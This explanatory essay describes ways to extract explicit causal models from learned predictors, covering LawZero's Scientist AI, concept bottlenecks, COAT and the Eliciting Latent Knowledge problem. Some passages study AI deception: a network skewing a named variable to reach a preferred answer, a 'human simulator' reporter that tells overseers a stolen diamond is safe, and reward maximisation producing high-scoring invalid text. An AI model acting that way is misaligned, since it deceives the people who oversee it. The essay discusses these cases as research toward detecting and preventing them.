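# Extracting explicit causal models from a learned predictor

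## What it means to route a prediction through a causal model

A learned predictor, such as a weather model, medical classifier or large language model, is a trained system that takes a question and some context and returns a probability or an answer. It usually does not show the basis for its answer, which is spread across millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like an argument. Extracting an explicit causal model means obtaining from the predictor a short list of variables with plain-language names, the cause-and-effect links between them, and the probabilities that go with those links. A person can check this model against what they already know and work out what would happen if part of it changed. Some AI safety researchers also hope it would help them notice a hidden goal, meaning an objective that shapes a system's outputs but that neither its designers nor its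 stated reasons disclose.

The simplest predictor to think about takes a sentence and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, wants to build one. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a predictor that receives the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but for which words come next, so it can assign a high probability to a popular falsehood.

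### A storm, a gate and a flood

Three sentences can describe a night in a valley below a dam: "a storm arrives tonight" (S), "the dam gate is open" (G) and "the valley floods" (F). S, G and F are true-or-false variables, and they are named variables because a sentence defines each one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow only sentences that assert a definite property of the world. "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" qualifies, but "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" do not.

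A structural causal model is a set of variables together with one equation for each, which computes the variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. For the valley, draw three independent random numbers between 0 and 1 every night, one per variable, and apply three rules:

- A storm arrives if the storm number falls below 0.3.
- The operators open the gate if the gate number falls below 0.9 on a storm night, or below 0.1 on any other night.
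- The valley floods if the flood number falls below 0.8 (storm, gate closed), below 0.1 (storm, gate open) or below 0.02 (no storm, gate in either position).

In this model, the storm influences the gate and the flood, and the gate influences the flood. Bengio and colleagues use the same definition in general form. Every variable *v* has a finite set of causal parents, some noise, and a function that computes its value from the parents and noise. Their model has as many variables as there are valid sentences, which is far too many to list, so they treat it as a program that returns the equation for any requested variable.

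Over 10,000 nights the three rules give, on average, these counts:

| Kind of night | Nights | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, gate closed | 300 | 240 |
| Storm, gate open | 2,700 | 270 |
| No storm, gate closed | 6,300 | 126 |
| No storm, gate open | 700 | 14 |

Now suppose the dam's log records the gate's position and any floods, but not the weather. There were 366 floods on the 6,600 nights with the gate closed, a rate of 0.055, and 284 floods on the 3,400 nights with the gate open, a rate of 0.084. Opening the gate therefore appears to increase the risk of flooding, and a town council relying on a predictor fitted to this log would order the gate shut.

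The council's order to keep the gate shut would nearly quadruple the number of floods. Over 10,000 nights, the operators' present habits produce 650 floods. With the gate shut every night, there would be 2,400 floods on the 3,000 stormy nights and 140 on the other 7,000, for a total of 2,540 and a rate of 0.254. With the gate open every night, there would be 300 floods on the stormy nights and 140 on the others, for a total of 440 and a rate of 0.044.

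The council needed to know the effect of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. An intervention that closes the gate is written do(G = closed). To model an intervention, one replaces the rule that normally decides the gate's position with the chosen value and leaves the other rules alone. Observing an open gate and opening it oneself give different probabilities of a storm, because the operators open the gate when a storm is coming. Of the 3,400 nights with an open gate, 2,700 are storm nights, so observing an open gate raises the probability of a storm from 0.3 to 0.79. Opening the gate oneself does not cause a storm, so the probability stays at 0.3.

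A weather column in the log would solve this problem. It would show that an open gate cuts the flood rate from 0.8 to 0.1 on storm nights and makes no difference on other nights, so opening it is never the worse choice. Without that column, the storm is a latent variable, which must be inferred because it is never observed directly. The inference is easy with the model. Of the 650 floods, 510 happen on storm nights, so the probability of a storm given only a flood is 0.78.

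Getting the model is harder, because a wrong model can fit the log exactly. Suppose a rival model leaves out the weather and has the gate cause floods at a rate of 0.055 when closed and 0.084 when open. It reproduces every frequency in the two-column log but gives the wrong answer to both do() questions, and logging more of the same two columns would not expose the error. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting from a preference for causal models with short descriptions. On this log alone, that preference would favour the rival, which needs three numbers where the true model needs six. Their remedy is to use a wider range of data. A storm also explains the power cuts, the blocked road and the neighbours' messages the next morning, while a model without the storm has to explain each of those separately. They assume that with enough data such shared hidden facts come to dominate. This seems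 right for storms but is less obvious for hidden facts that leave fewer traces.

### The world, the beliefs and the computation

Suppose someone questions a predictor about the valley at length and then presents the three rules above as its extracted model. The rules might describe the valley, the predictor's beliefs, or the computation by which the network gets from a question to an answer. "Beliefs" here means only the probabilities the predictor would give in answer to every possible question, including do() questions. People easily mix up these three, and this causes a good deal of confusion about explanations of AI systems.

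An extracted model is *accurate* if it correctly describes the world and *faithful* if it correctly describes how the predictor reaches its answer, and it can have either property without the other.

Suppose a network learned only from the two-column log and returns 0.084 for an open gate, whether the query is about seeing the gate open or about opening it. An extracted model with a single link from gate to flood and the log's two rates could be perfectly faithful to this network but would still be wrong about the valley. An engineer would find out by reading the extracted model that the network must not be used to advise the council.

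The opposite case is harder to spot. Suppose a network has memorised the right answers, 0.254 and 0.044, and has nothing inside it that corresponds to a storm. The three rules are accurate and match this network's answers to both questions, but they are not faithful to it. If the input now says that storms are twice as likely this season, the rules put the flood risk with the gate shut at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.488, while the network still outputs 0.254. An unfaithful model can therefore agree with the predictor on every question tried so far and still give the wrong idea of how it will answer a new one.

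Bengio and colleagues draw a related set of distinctions. They write *P\** for the true probabilities in the world, *P_n* for the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would hold after seeing a dataset of *n* records, and *Q* for the trained predictor, which approximates *P_n*. The predictor can therefore be wrong about the valley either because the records are too few or too lopsided, or because the network hasn't learned what the records support. More computing power can help the network learn, but it can't supply missing records. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety result holds relative to *P_n*, not *P\**.

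None of those three symbols refers to what happens inside the network, which matters if the concern is deception. A network might hold some representation of the valley that never shows up in the probabilities it returns. A full account of its beliefs, in the thin sense, would then omit that representation, and only a faithful description of the computation would include it. Someone looking for a hidden goal therefore needs a faithful description, while an engineer who only wants good flood forecasts can do without one, at least while conditions stay the same.

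### Explaining the answer and computing it

Most explanations of a predictor's answer are produced after the answer. If a user asks a language model for the flood risk with the gate open, it may return 0.044. If the user then asks why, it may return a paragraph about open gates letting water past before the reservoir fills. The paragraph may be true of dams, but the number doesn't depend on it. Changing the paragraph to make storms twice as likely would leave the 0.044 unchanged, because the network had already produced it. Reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer is an intermediate case, because the text can affect the answer but the network still computes the answer from the original question as well.

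A causal bottleneck removes that freedom by computing the final answer only from the extracted model, so the explanation can't diverge from the answer. Suppose the predictor gives a storm probability of 0.3 and, with the gate open, a flood probability of 0.1 if there is a storm and 0.02 if there isn't. The probability of a flood with the gate open is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.044. Anyone who disputes the storm probability can replace it with 0.6, which changes the answer to 0.068.

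When a prediction has to pass through a causal model, distorting it requires distorting a named part of the model. Suppose something in training had pushed the network towards making a closed gate look safe, with a flood risk under 0.1. If the explanation were written after the prediction, the network could return 0.09 with some reassuring text. With a bottleneck, it could instead give a false storm probability of 0.1, making the flood risk 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098, but anyone with a forecast for tonight could challenge that storm probability.

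The guarantee makes the extracted model faithful only about the last step, from parts to answer, and doesn't cover how the network arrived at 0.3 for the storm. It also doesn't make the model accurate. A bottleneck that contains only the gate and the flood will faithfully compute the council's bad advice. The named variables can also carry information to the answer that isn't part of what their names mean, which is called leakage. For example, if floods also come from melting snow, and the model has no variable for snow, then training for good flood forecasts rewards a network that raises the "storm" number on warm spring nights. This improves the forecasts, but the number no longer represents only the storm.

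### Where the idea comes from

Routing a prediction through a causal model draws on several lines of work. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that a person has named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then compute the final label from those concepts. In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues used causal abstraction to test whether a small causal model matches what happens inside a large neural network. The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a system to report what it has learned about the world when training might instead teach it to report whatever a human would find convincing.

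Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed Scientist AI in February 2025, a few months before LawZero existed. They objected that the leading companies were building agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals, using training methods that could produce goals nobody intended. They wanted a system that models the world and has no preferences about it. The formal paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, which LawZero released on 2 July 2026, turned the proposal into definitions, requirements and a few theorems.

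### Scientist AI, on paper and in practice

The Scientist AI design has three stages. In the first, contextualisation, a program rewrites the training data to distinguish "a hydrologist wrote on Monday that the valley will flood" from "the valley will flood". Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements are entered as facts. In the second stage, the predictor *Q* is trained on these records to approximate the probabilities of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, with no feedback about the later effects of its answers. *Q* can answer a question directly or use latent statements proposed by another model, the Explainer. For the flood question, the Explainer might propose "a storm arrives tonight". *Q* then estimates the probability of a storm, and the system averages *Q*'s flood estimates over sampled cases with and without one. In the third stage, ordinary computer code called the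 Scaffold controls whether the answer is released. It has *Q* estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of harms the designers have listed, and withholds the answer if the increase passes a threshold. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. *Q* estimates the chance at 55%, but the system withholds that figure because the check estimates a 30% chance of harm from releasing it.

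LawZero's documents differ on whether this design contains a causal bottleneck. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, states that "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure", meaning a causal model with variables named in ordinary language. In the formal paper, Bengio and colleagues allow *Q* to answer directly, use the same symbol for direct answers and answers that go through the Explainer, and allow the Explainer to omit the links between its statements. They describe the Explainer as a way to save computation. A direct answer doesn't pass through an explicit causal model, so a builder who wants the bottleneck will have to add it as a requirement.

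The mathematics does use interventions, though mostly for a purpose unrelated to dams. Bengio and colleagues apply do() to the system's own released predictions, because a forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose the valley's operators drop their old habits and open the gate exactly when the published flood risk is above 0.1. Publishing 0.254 leads them to open the gate, which makes the true risk 0.044, but publishing 0.044 leads them to leave it shut, which makes the true risk 0.254. No number they could be given matches the risk that results from publishing it. The formal paper allows for such cases, and for cases in which several numbers would come true, and leaves the choice to the Scaffold, which can pick the number with the smallest mismatch. In the valley that is a number just above 0.1, which also gets the gate opened. Bengio and colleagues want visible code with audited rules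 to make such choices, so that the predictor never has an incentive to learn to make them.

LawZero does not seem to have published results from a trained Scientist AI as of late November 2026. Its *Research* page then listed three papers: the 2025 proposal, the non-technical overview and one set of experiments. The experiments tested whether ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, can detect that someone has disturbed their internal activations. They did not test the Scientist AI design. The page is incomplete, since it omits the formal paper, so the absence of results there is only weak evidence that none have been published.

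The formal paper reports no trained system. It sets out requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm, and it states that no experiment has yet verified whether current training procedures give the predictor the expressive power of a language model. It also states that the real predictor should not start from an existing language model, although experiments that do so would count as evidence about the approach. Training from scratch at a useful scale is expensive, and LawZero has been raising money and computing resources for it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars in September, part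 of it for computing infrastructure.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the work will not take a decade because it can reuse most of the tools behind today's models. He plans to start with a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' agents, then build an agent on the same principles. The latest date for anything usable comes from a November 2026 magazine piece, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* According to the piece, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The piece is an admiring excerpt from a book of Canadian ideas for that year and gives no technical detail.

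## How the named variables are proposed

In the flood example, someone had already decided which variables mattered, such as the storm and the gate. A system that extracts a causal model has to choose the variables itself from all the sentences it could write about the valley.

The Markov blanket can be used to test whether a list of variables is complete. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes the rest useless for predicting it. It contains the variable's direct causes, direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the valley, the storm and the gate form the Markov blanket of the flood. The test only compares variables already on the list, so a system still needs a source of candidates. It can ask a language model for them, train a model to propose them, or take them from the features inside a trained network.

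### Asking a language model

The simplest method is to ask a language model which variables a text contains. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron et al., 2024) does this with a single prompt. The model lists the events in the text, giving each a description, a range of possible values and the value it actually took. It links two events wherever the text explicitly mentions that one caused the other. It also proposes hidden variables, which are unreported factors that probably influenced the events, and gives them a description and links but no value. From a sentence about travel restrictions reducing airlines' revenues, the model might extract "travel restrictions" (true or false), "airline revenues" (one of a few levels) and the link between them. A second prompt can merge the results from several documents.

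They tested the method on Cladder, a collection of short puzzles that each describe three or four variables and state every cause. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came close to the true structure, needing an average of 0.6 and 0.9 corrections to a variable or link. GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.1 needed about 2.5. The models then used the structure poorly. GPT-4o answered 52% of the what-if questions correctly (guessing would give 50%), and 61% when given the true structure. In one puzzle, it built the right graph but then misread an "or" as an "and".

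These models are very outdated, so their scores matter less than what the test measured. The puzzles name all their variables, so a model can pass by copying them out. For hidden variables, the paper gives only an illustration from news about the oil price, with no true graph to compare against. In an example about Malaysia's economy during the pandemic, two models gave the hidden factor different values but reached the same conclusions. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can omit confounders, which are common causes like the storm.

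Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, add a statistical check that sends the language model back for better variables. Their method, COAT, needs records that pair an outcome with some text or images, such as a customer's rating and review. Suppose the dam's operators keep a diary alongside the log. One round of COAT would then go as follows:

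1. A language model reads a few diary entries, grouped by whether the valley flooded, and proposes factors with a written criterion for each value. "Heavy rain" might be 1 if the entry mentions heavy rain, −1 if it mentions dry weather, and 0 otherwise.
2. Another language model applies the criteria to every entry, which produces a table.
3. A causal-discovery algorithm, which is statistical software that looks for causal structure in tables, checks whether each factor still helps to predict floods once the others are known.
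4. The program groups the nights by the factors it has kept and finds the group where floods are hardest to predict. The language model reads entries from that group in the next round.

The last step supplies the feedback, but it can select the wrong nights for the language model to read. If the gate is the only factor found so far, floods are harder to predict on open-gate nights, when they are somewhat more common, than on closed-gate nights, so the language model would read entries from open-gate nights. Storms occurred on 95% of the open-gate nights with a flood and 78% of those without one, so a handful of entries would hardly show the difference. The difference is much larger on closed-gate nights, where the figures are 66% and 1%. A language model would probably propose storms anyway, because its training text connects them with floods, and this background knowledge is the reason for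 using one.

Liu and colleagues ran their main test on invented apple ratings. Size, aroma and taste caused the rating, and the rating and nutritional value both affected market potential. The other five factors form the Markov blanket of the rating. Juiciness was a decoy, related to the rating but outside the blanket. GPT-4 wrote 200 reviews from the hidden values, and the method had to recover the five factors from the reviews.

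In one comparison, GPT-4 given only the topic found an average of 2.7 of the five factors and added 2.3 unrelated to the data. It found 3.0 with sample reviews and 4.0 with the feedback loop. On a combined score where 1 means all five factors and no others, the three setups scored 0.49, 0.72 and 0.85. Newer models do better, and GPT-OSS-120B scored between 0.97 and 1.00. The loop also recovers from some bad proposals. When the researchers planted juiciness in the first round, the software dropped it in the second, and it rejected a planted "colour" factor immediately.

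Apples are an easy subject because most people could guess what an apple review will mention. In a test on the causes of a shoulder complaint, an old seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.08 from the topic alone, 0.80 after seeing sample records and 0.86 with the full loop, so most of the gain came from seeing the records. The loop helped GPT-4 more, raising its score from 0.50 with samples to 0.80.

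Liu and colleagues also prove that the loop converges. Let *p* be the chance that a round produces a useful factor, and let *C* be the smallest share of the remaining information about the outcome that a useful factor captures. After *t* rounds, the share still unexplained is roughly (1 − *C*) to the power *tp*. With *p* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.3, ten rounds leave about 17%. The proof assumes that *p* stays above zero as long as anything remains to be explained, so it doesn't cover the case where the missing cause is one that the language model would never propose.

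### Training a model to propose

In the Scientist AI design, the Explainer learns to propose the latent statements that the Predictor then judges. Bengio and colleagues compare a good proposal to a proof sketch, which can make someone much more confident in a conjecture than the axioms alone would. The system can return the statements with its answer as an explanation.

A bad proposal from the Explainer does little harm, because the Predictor estimates how likely it is. If the Explainer proposes "an earthquake cracks the dam tonight", the Predictor should assign it a tiny probability, so the flood estimate will barely move and only some computation is wasted. Leaving out the storm is worse, because the Predictor then has to estimate the flood risk without considering the storm explicitly, which is the situation the Explainer was meant to improve.

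An Explainer therefore needs training that rewards a good spread of proposals. Bengio and colleagues liken its proposals to chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before an answer, and cite Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, a paper that Bengio co-wrote. It treats the text between a question and its answer as a latent variable. Call the question *X*, the answer *Y* and the text in between *Z*. The probability of the answer is a sum over every possible *Z*:

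p(Y given X) = sum over Z of p(Z given X) × p(Y given X and Z)

Most texts contribute almost nothing to this sum. The objective is to train a sampler *q* that produces each *Z* in proportion to its joint probability with the question and answer:

q(Z) ∝ p(X, Z, Y)

Suppose the council has ordered the gate open, and the valley floods anyway. The chance of a storm is still 0.3. Suppose also that floods without a storm have two possible causes:

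| Explanation | Chance that it happens | Chance of a flood if it does | Product | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm arrives | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 68% |
| No storm, but snow melts quickly | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 23% |
| No storm, but a landslide blocks the river | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 9% |

The products add up to 0.044, the flood risk with the gate open. A method that looks for the single best explanation will propose the storm every time, so a town that relies on it will watch the weather forecast and ignore the snow. A sampler that draws each explanation in proportion to its share has a 92% chance of proposing the snow at least once in ten draws, and a 61% chance of proposing the landslide.

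The product is easy to calculate for any one text, but there are too many possible texts to add up all the products and divide, as one can with three candidates. Hu and colleagues avoid the sum by using a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a training method that works with ratios. The training loss takes two points at which a text could have stopped and measures how well the sampler's probabilities of stopping there match the scores of the two versions. When the loss reaches zero everywhere, the sampler produces any two explanations in the ratio of their scores, so the storm appears three times as often as the snow. "Amortizing" in the paper's title refers to doing the computationally heavy search once, during training, so that the sampler can then propose explanations for new questions directly.

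The experiments used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. In one task, the model classified sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective by drawing ten explanations and taking a majority vote over the answers. With 10 labelled examples, the GFlowNet reached 71.4% accuracy, against 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. With 20 examples, the GFlowNet reached 81.1% and ordinary fine-tuning 69.1%. With 50, ordinary fine-tuning was ahead, at 89.7% against 87.7%.

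The gains were larger in arithmetic, where the model had to break a sum into steps for a simple calculator:

| Numbers in the sum | GFlowNet | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reward maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 5 (longer than any in training) | 40.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

Reward maximisation used the same kind of score but pushed the model towards whatever scored highest. The model found high-scoring texts that weren't valid instructions to the calculator. This is good evidence for sampling in proportion to the score, at least when the score is imperfect.

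Hu and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that an Explainer would work. They point out that their method should also work when *Z* is a set of statements, but they tested only free text and models of up to six billion parameters. They also measured the accuracy of the answers but not of the explanations. One of their example explanations, for the answer "subjective", is "This review expresses personal feelings." It raises the probability of the right answer mostly by restating it, and an Explainer with the same objective could learn to do that too.

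### Naming the network's own features

Prompting and the Explainer both start with words, but the predictor may not use anything corresponding to those words in its computation. The alternative is to find the variables inside the network first and then name them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers.

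The method begins with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. It discards features that almost never activate. For each remaining feature, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't, half of them chosen because they look similar to the first ten. GPT-4.1 then writes a short name for the feature, which can't be the name of a class such as "barn swallow". A program merges names with nearly identical meanings.

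De Santis and colleagues warn that a name is "only a hypothesis" about what a feature does, so before using the names as variables, they have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. They then train a new layer to predict those labels from the original network's activations, followed by a simple classifier whose only inputs are the concepts. For bird species, this gave 278 concepts at about 16 US cents each.

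Concept models become more accurate when they can use more concepts per decision, partly through leakage, so the comparison holds that number fixed. In the results below, five concepts account on average for at least 95% of the evidence for or against a class. (MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes this as a limit of five per prediction, but it is an average.)

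| Task | Original network | De Santis and colleagues | Best earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method beats the earlier ones by 5 to 10 percentage points but still trails the original network by 3 to 7. For birds and skin lesions, the closest rival is a version that De Santis and colleagues modified because the original's training labels revealed the answer. Starting from network features doesn't guarantee success. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) had already used a sparse autoencoder, but only on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and it took each name from a fixed vocabulary. It reached at most 48% on birds in the same comparison.

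These are image classifiers with a flat list of concepts and no causal links between them. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues study language models and use a more causal criterion, counting something as a concept if changing it alone can switch the model's behaviour. Their example is a model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Its answer depends on occupation and, for middle-income jobs, also on gender. The method groups the inputs by the model's answers and looks for a few directions in the activations, where shifting along just one can move an input from one group to another. On artificial data with two hidden factors, it scored between 0.90 and 1.0 for separating the factors, while simpler methods scored at most 0.30. The directions have no names, so somebody still has to work out that one of them means "occupation".

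The best source of variables depends on what the extracted model is for. The network in the first section had memorised the right flood risks without representing a storm. A language model would suggest the storm as a variable, which would describe the valley accurately but misrepresent the network. A search through the network's features would find no storm, which is the correct result for someone checking how the network works.

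### Missing, overlapping and vague variables

Each source can miss causes, for different reasons. A prompted model can propose only what the text mentions or what it can guess. COAT needs each factor to leave a trace in the records or to be measurable by an outside tool, so it can't identify a storm from the diary of an operator who never writes about the weather. The sampler of Hu and colleagues learns largely from explanations it has already tried, and they describe the search for more complex ones as an open problem. Sparse autoencoders find only what the network represents, and the filtering step can remove a rare but important feature, such as a flood forecaster's feature for landslides, which might be active on one night in a hundred.

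Overlapping variables cause a different problem. If the list contains both "a storm arrives tonight" and "heavy rain falls tonight", each adds almost nothing to a flood prediction once the other is known. A program that tests each one with the other held fixed could find that neither matters. Liu and colleagues recommend filtering out near-duplicates before the causal analysis. De Santis and colleagues merge concepts by comparing their names, which catches two phrasings of one idea but misses differently named concepts that always occur together. Sparse autoencoders can also split a single concept into several variables. Goyal and colleagues cite a case where "Einstein" was split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Each part is readable, but testing the effect of removing Einstein now requires changing three variables.

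Some names are too vague to check, or describe something the data can't show. For the skin-lesion images, De Santis and colleagues found that language models had proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't confirm. COAT's written criteria are a sensible defence, but its standard template gives the value 0 both to intermediate cases and to cases the text doesn't mention, so a diary entry about light drizzle and one that doesn't mention the weather would look the same in the table. Even a clear criterion doesn't guarantee that a variable will keep the meaning of its name once training begins.

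### When proposals follow common opinion

A language model's proposals come from what people have written, so they are likely to be good where people already understand the subject. Liu and colleagues tested a version of the apple world in which market potential influenced the rating, whereas the language models tended to assume the reverse. When the models had to work out the relationship by reading samples, GPT-4.1-mini got 0% of the details right and DeepSeek-V3 got 10%. With COAT's statistical checks, the figures rose to 60% and 90%, although individual runs varied a lot. Data can correct a wrong belief about variables already on the list, but it helps less with a variable that nobody has proposed.

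The sampler of Hu and colleagues has this bias built into its objective, which scores an explanation by the probability a language model gives its text. An explanation that people rarely write down therefore gets a low score even if it is true. Hu and colleagues state that their method improves inference but does not change the model's knowledge. Scoring with the Scientist AI Predictor should help, if its probabilities track truth better than popularity. Once the Explainer had proposed the landslide, it would then not score low just because people rarely write about it.

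Features taken from a network could in principle go beyond common opinion, because a network can learn distinctions that people have never named. De Santis and colleagues mention researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The naming step can undo this advantage. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which uses a similar procedure on CLIP, has a language model score candidate concepts by how useful they look, then drops the low-scoring ones. This filter might discard real concepts because they are unfamiliar.

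Current models still have trouble with unfamiliar situations. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models in simulated worlds with altered physics, such as one where heavier objects fall more slowly. The models could move objects and build tools, but had no hint about what to investigate. GPT-6-Astra discovered the altered law 16.7% of the time, and the other 11 models never did. To succeed, a model had to notice something odd, run suitable experiments and report the law with evidence, so some models may have identified the right variable but failed because they tested it poorly.

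## Whether a variable means what its name says

A variable called "the dam gate is open" is useful to the council only if its value depends on the gate. Training rewards a predictor for matching its records, and on most nights the gate's position, the company's statements about it and the residents' beliefs all agree. A variable with this name could therefore track any of the three and score about equally well. The difference would show only on nights when people are wrong about the gate, which is when the council most needs help.

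### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary building that protects a diamond to explain the problem. The AI system that operates the building's machinery is built around a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video they would approve of.

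Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the judges have to rely on the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake looks as good to them as a plan that stops the thief. But the predictor had to account for the swap to predict the footage correctly. Its information about the fake is called latent knowledge because the video doesn't show it.

The obvious remedy is to ask. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which is an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's internal computation. The reporter learns from scenes that are simple enough for people to label with confidence. The hope is that it will also answer honestly about scenes that nobody can label. Two very different reporters would fit the labels:

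- The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond inside the predictor and converts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's position lies inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Both reporters give the right answer on every scene that people label correctly, so they have the same training loss on those scenes. If people mislabel some scenes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. When a plan fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

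More labels of the same kind don't help, because each label is a person's conclusion and the human simulator predicts people's conclusions. Better-informed labellers help only up to a point. Suppose a person operates the vault and exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator can label this tampering correctly even if an onlooker would miss it. Such labels expose a reporter that imitates the onlooker, but not one that imitates an onlooker patient enough to check all hundred weaknesses. AI assistants could teach the labellers new science, but the reporter could then imitate the better-educated labellers. It would still fail on an attack that relied on something none of them understood, such as an unfamiliar property of transistors.

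This argument shows only that training could produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case and state that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. There is some evidence that real models have knowledge worth eliciting. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that some directions in their activations track the truth of statements. These findings don't settle which reporter training on human labels would produce.

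### From a sentence to a latent variable

To address this, LawZero stops using human answers as labels for the facts of interest. Unless someone has measured or proved a fact, the predictor has to infer it from records that separate the fact from what people said about it.

Suppose the company that runs the dam says in a press release, "The gate was open all night." Contextualisation records this as a *communication act*, with its source and date: "The dam company's press release of 4 March stated that the gate was open throughout the night of 3 March." This record is true even if the company lied.

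The system would record a reading from a river gauge below the dam as a factual observation, without attributing it to a speaker. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a Flat Earth Society page claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The system records that the page made this claim in 2025, but the predictor should give the claim itself a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

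The predictor then has to explain why the company issued its statement. The Explainer can propose various causes, such as fear of a lawsuit, but the latent variables must include "The gate was open throughout the night of 3 March," which states the company's claim without attributing it to the company. The predictor must give this variable a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the variable helps to explain the records. Bengio gives a practical reason for this rule in the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Few records qualify as facts, so the predictor would otherwise get little training on factual statements.

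Some invented numbers show how the inference works. The operators open the gate on 34% of nights. Suppose the company would issue its statement with probability 0.9 if the gate had been open, and with probability 0.6 if it had been shut, because it wants to avoid blame either way. Given the statement, the probability that the gate was open is

0.34 × 0.9 / (0.34 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.6) = 0.44.

The company's statement raises the probability that the gate was open only from 0.34 to 0.44, because the company would often have issued it even if the gate had been closed. If the gauge then shows a low flow, which happens on 5% of open-gate nights and 90% of closed-gate nights, that probability drops to 0.04, while the probability that the company claimed the gate was open stays at 1. A user can ask about the gate or about the claim and get different answers.

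### What holds the meaning in place

The words "the gate was open" don't by themselves force the variable to represent an open gate. If the records contain press releases but no measurements, a model in which the variable means the opposite explains them equally well:

| Meaning of "the gate was open" | Chance that it is true | Chance of the statement if true | Chance of the statement if false | Overall chance of the statement |
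|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate was open | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.702 |
| The gate was shut | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.702 |

More press releases would not help, because the two models differ only in what they call true.

Bengio and colleagues rely on the rest of the data to rule out the reversed meaning. The same words appear in the latent variable and inside the company's claim, so it is most economical for a network to learn one representation for both. People are also generally more likely to assert a sentence when it is true. A model can apply this rule to millions of sentences, whereas the reversed meaning needs exceptions for this gate, for "the gate was not shut" and for the French translation. The reversed meaning also has to fit sentences that the claim entails or contradicts, and any gauge readings that bear on them. They call this *semantic anchoring*. A hidden meaning makes the model's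 description longer, so it has to improve the model's predictions of the records enough to make up for the added length.

This is a good argument against reversed or arbitrary meanings, but it is weaker against a wrong meaning that is just as systematic as the right one. Suppose everyone in the valley judges the gate's position from a lamp on the dam wall, and the lamp is faulty on a few nights a year. Their statements about the gate follow the lamp more closely than the gate. A variable representing the lamp would explain those statements without exceptions, in both English and French. It would be a version of the human simulator, even though nobody had labelled anything.

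Bengio and colleagues expect shared facts to be the better explanation here, as with the storm, and add that the state of the world causes people's beliefs. A model with both a gate and a lamp can also explain why the gauge reading sometimes differs from what the residents say, but only if the data include some nights when the lamp was faulty and the gauge was working. No gauge can measure the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents, which the paper lists as unobservable. The meaning of a statement such as "the operator wanted the valley to flood" therefore has to be anchored indirectly, through its links to statements about things people can observe.

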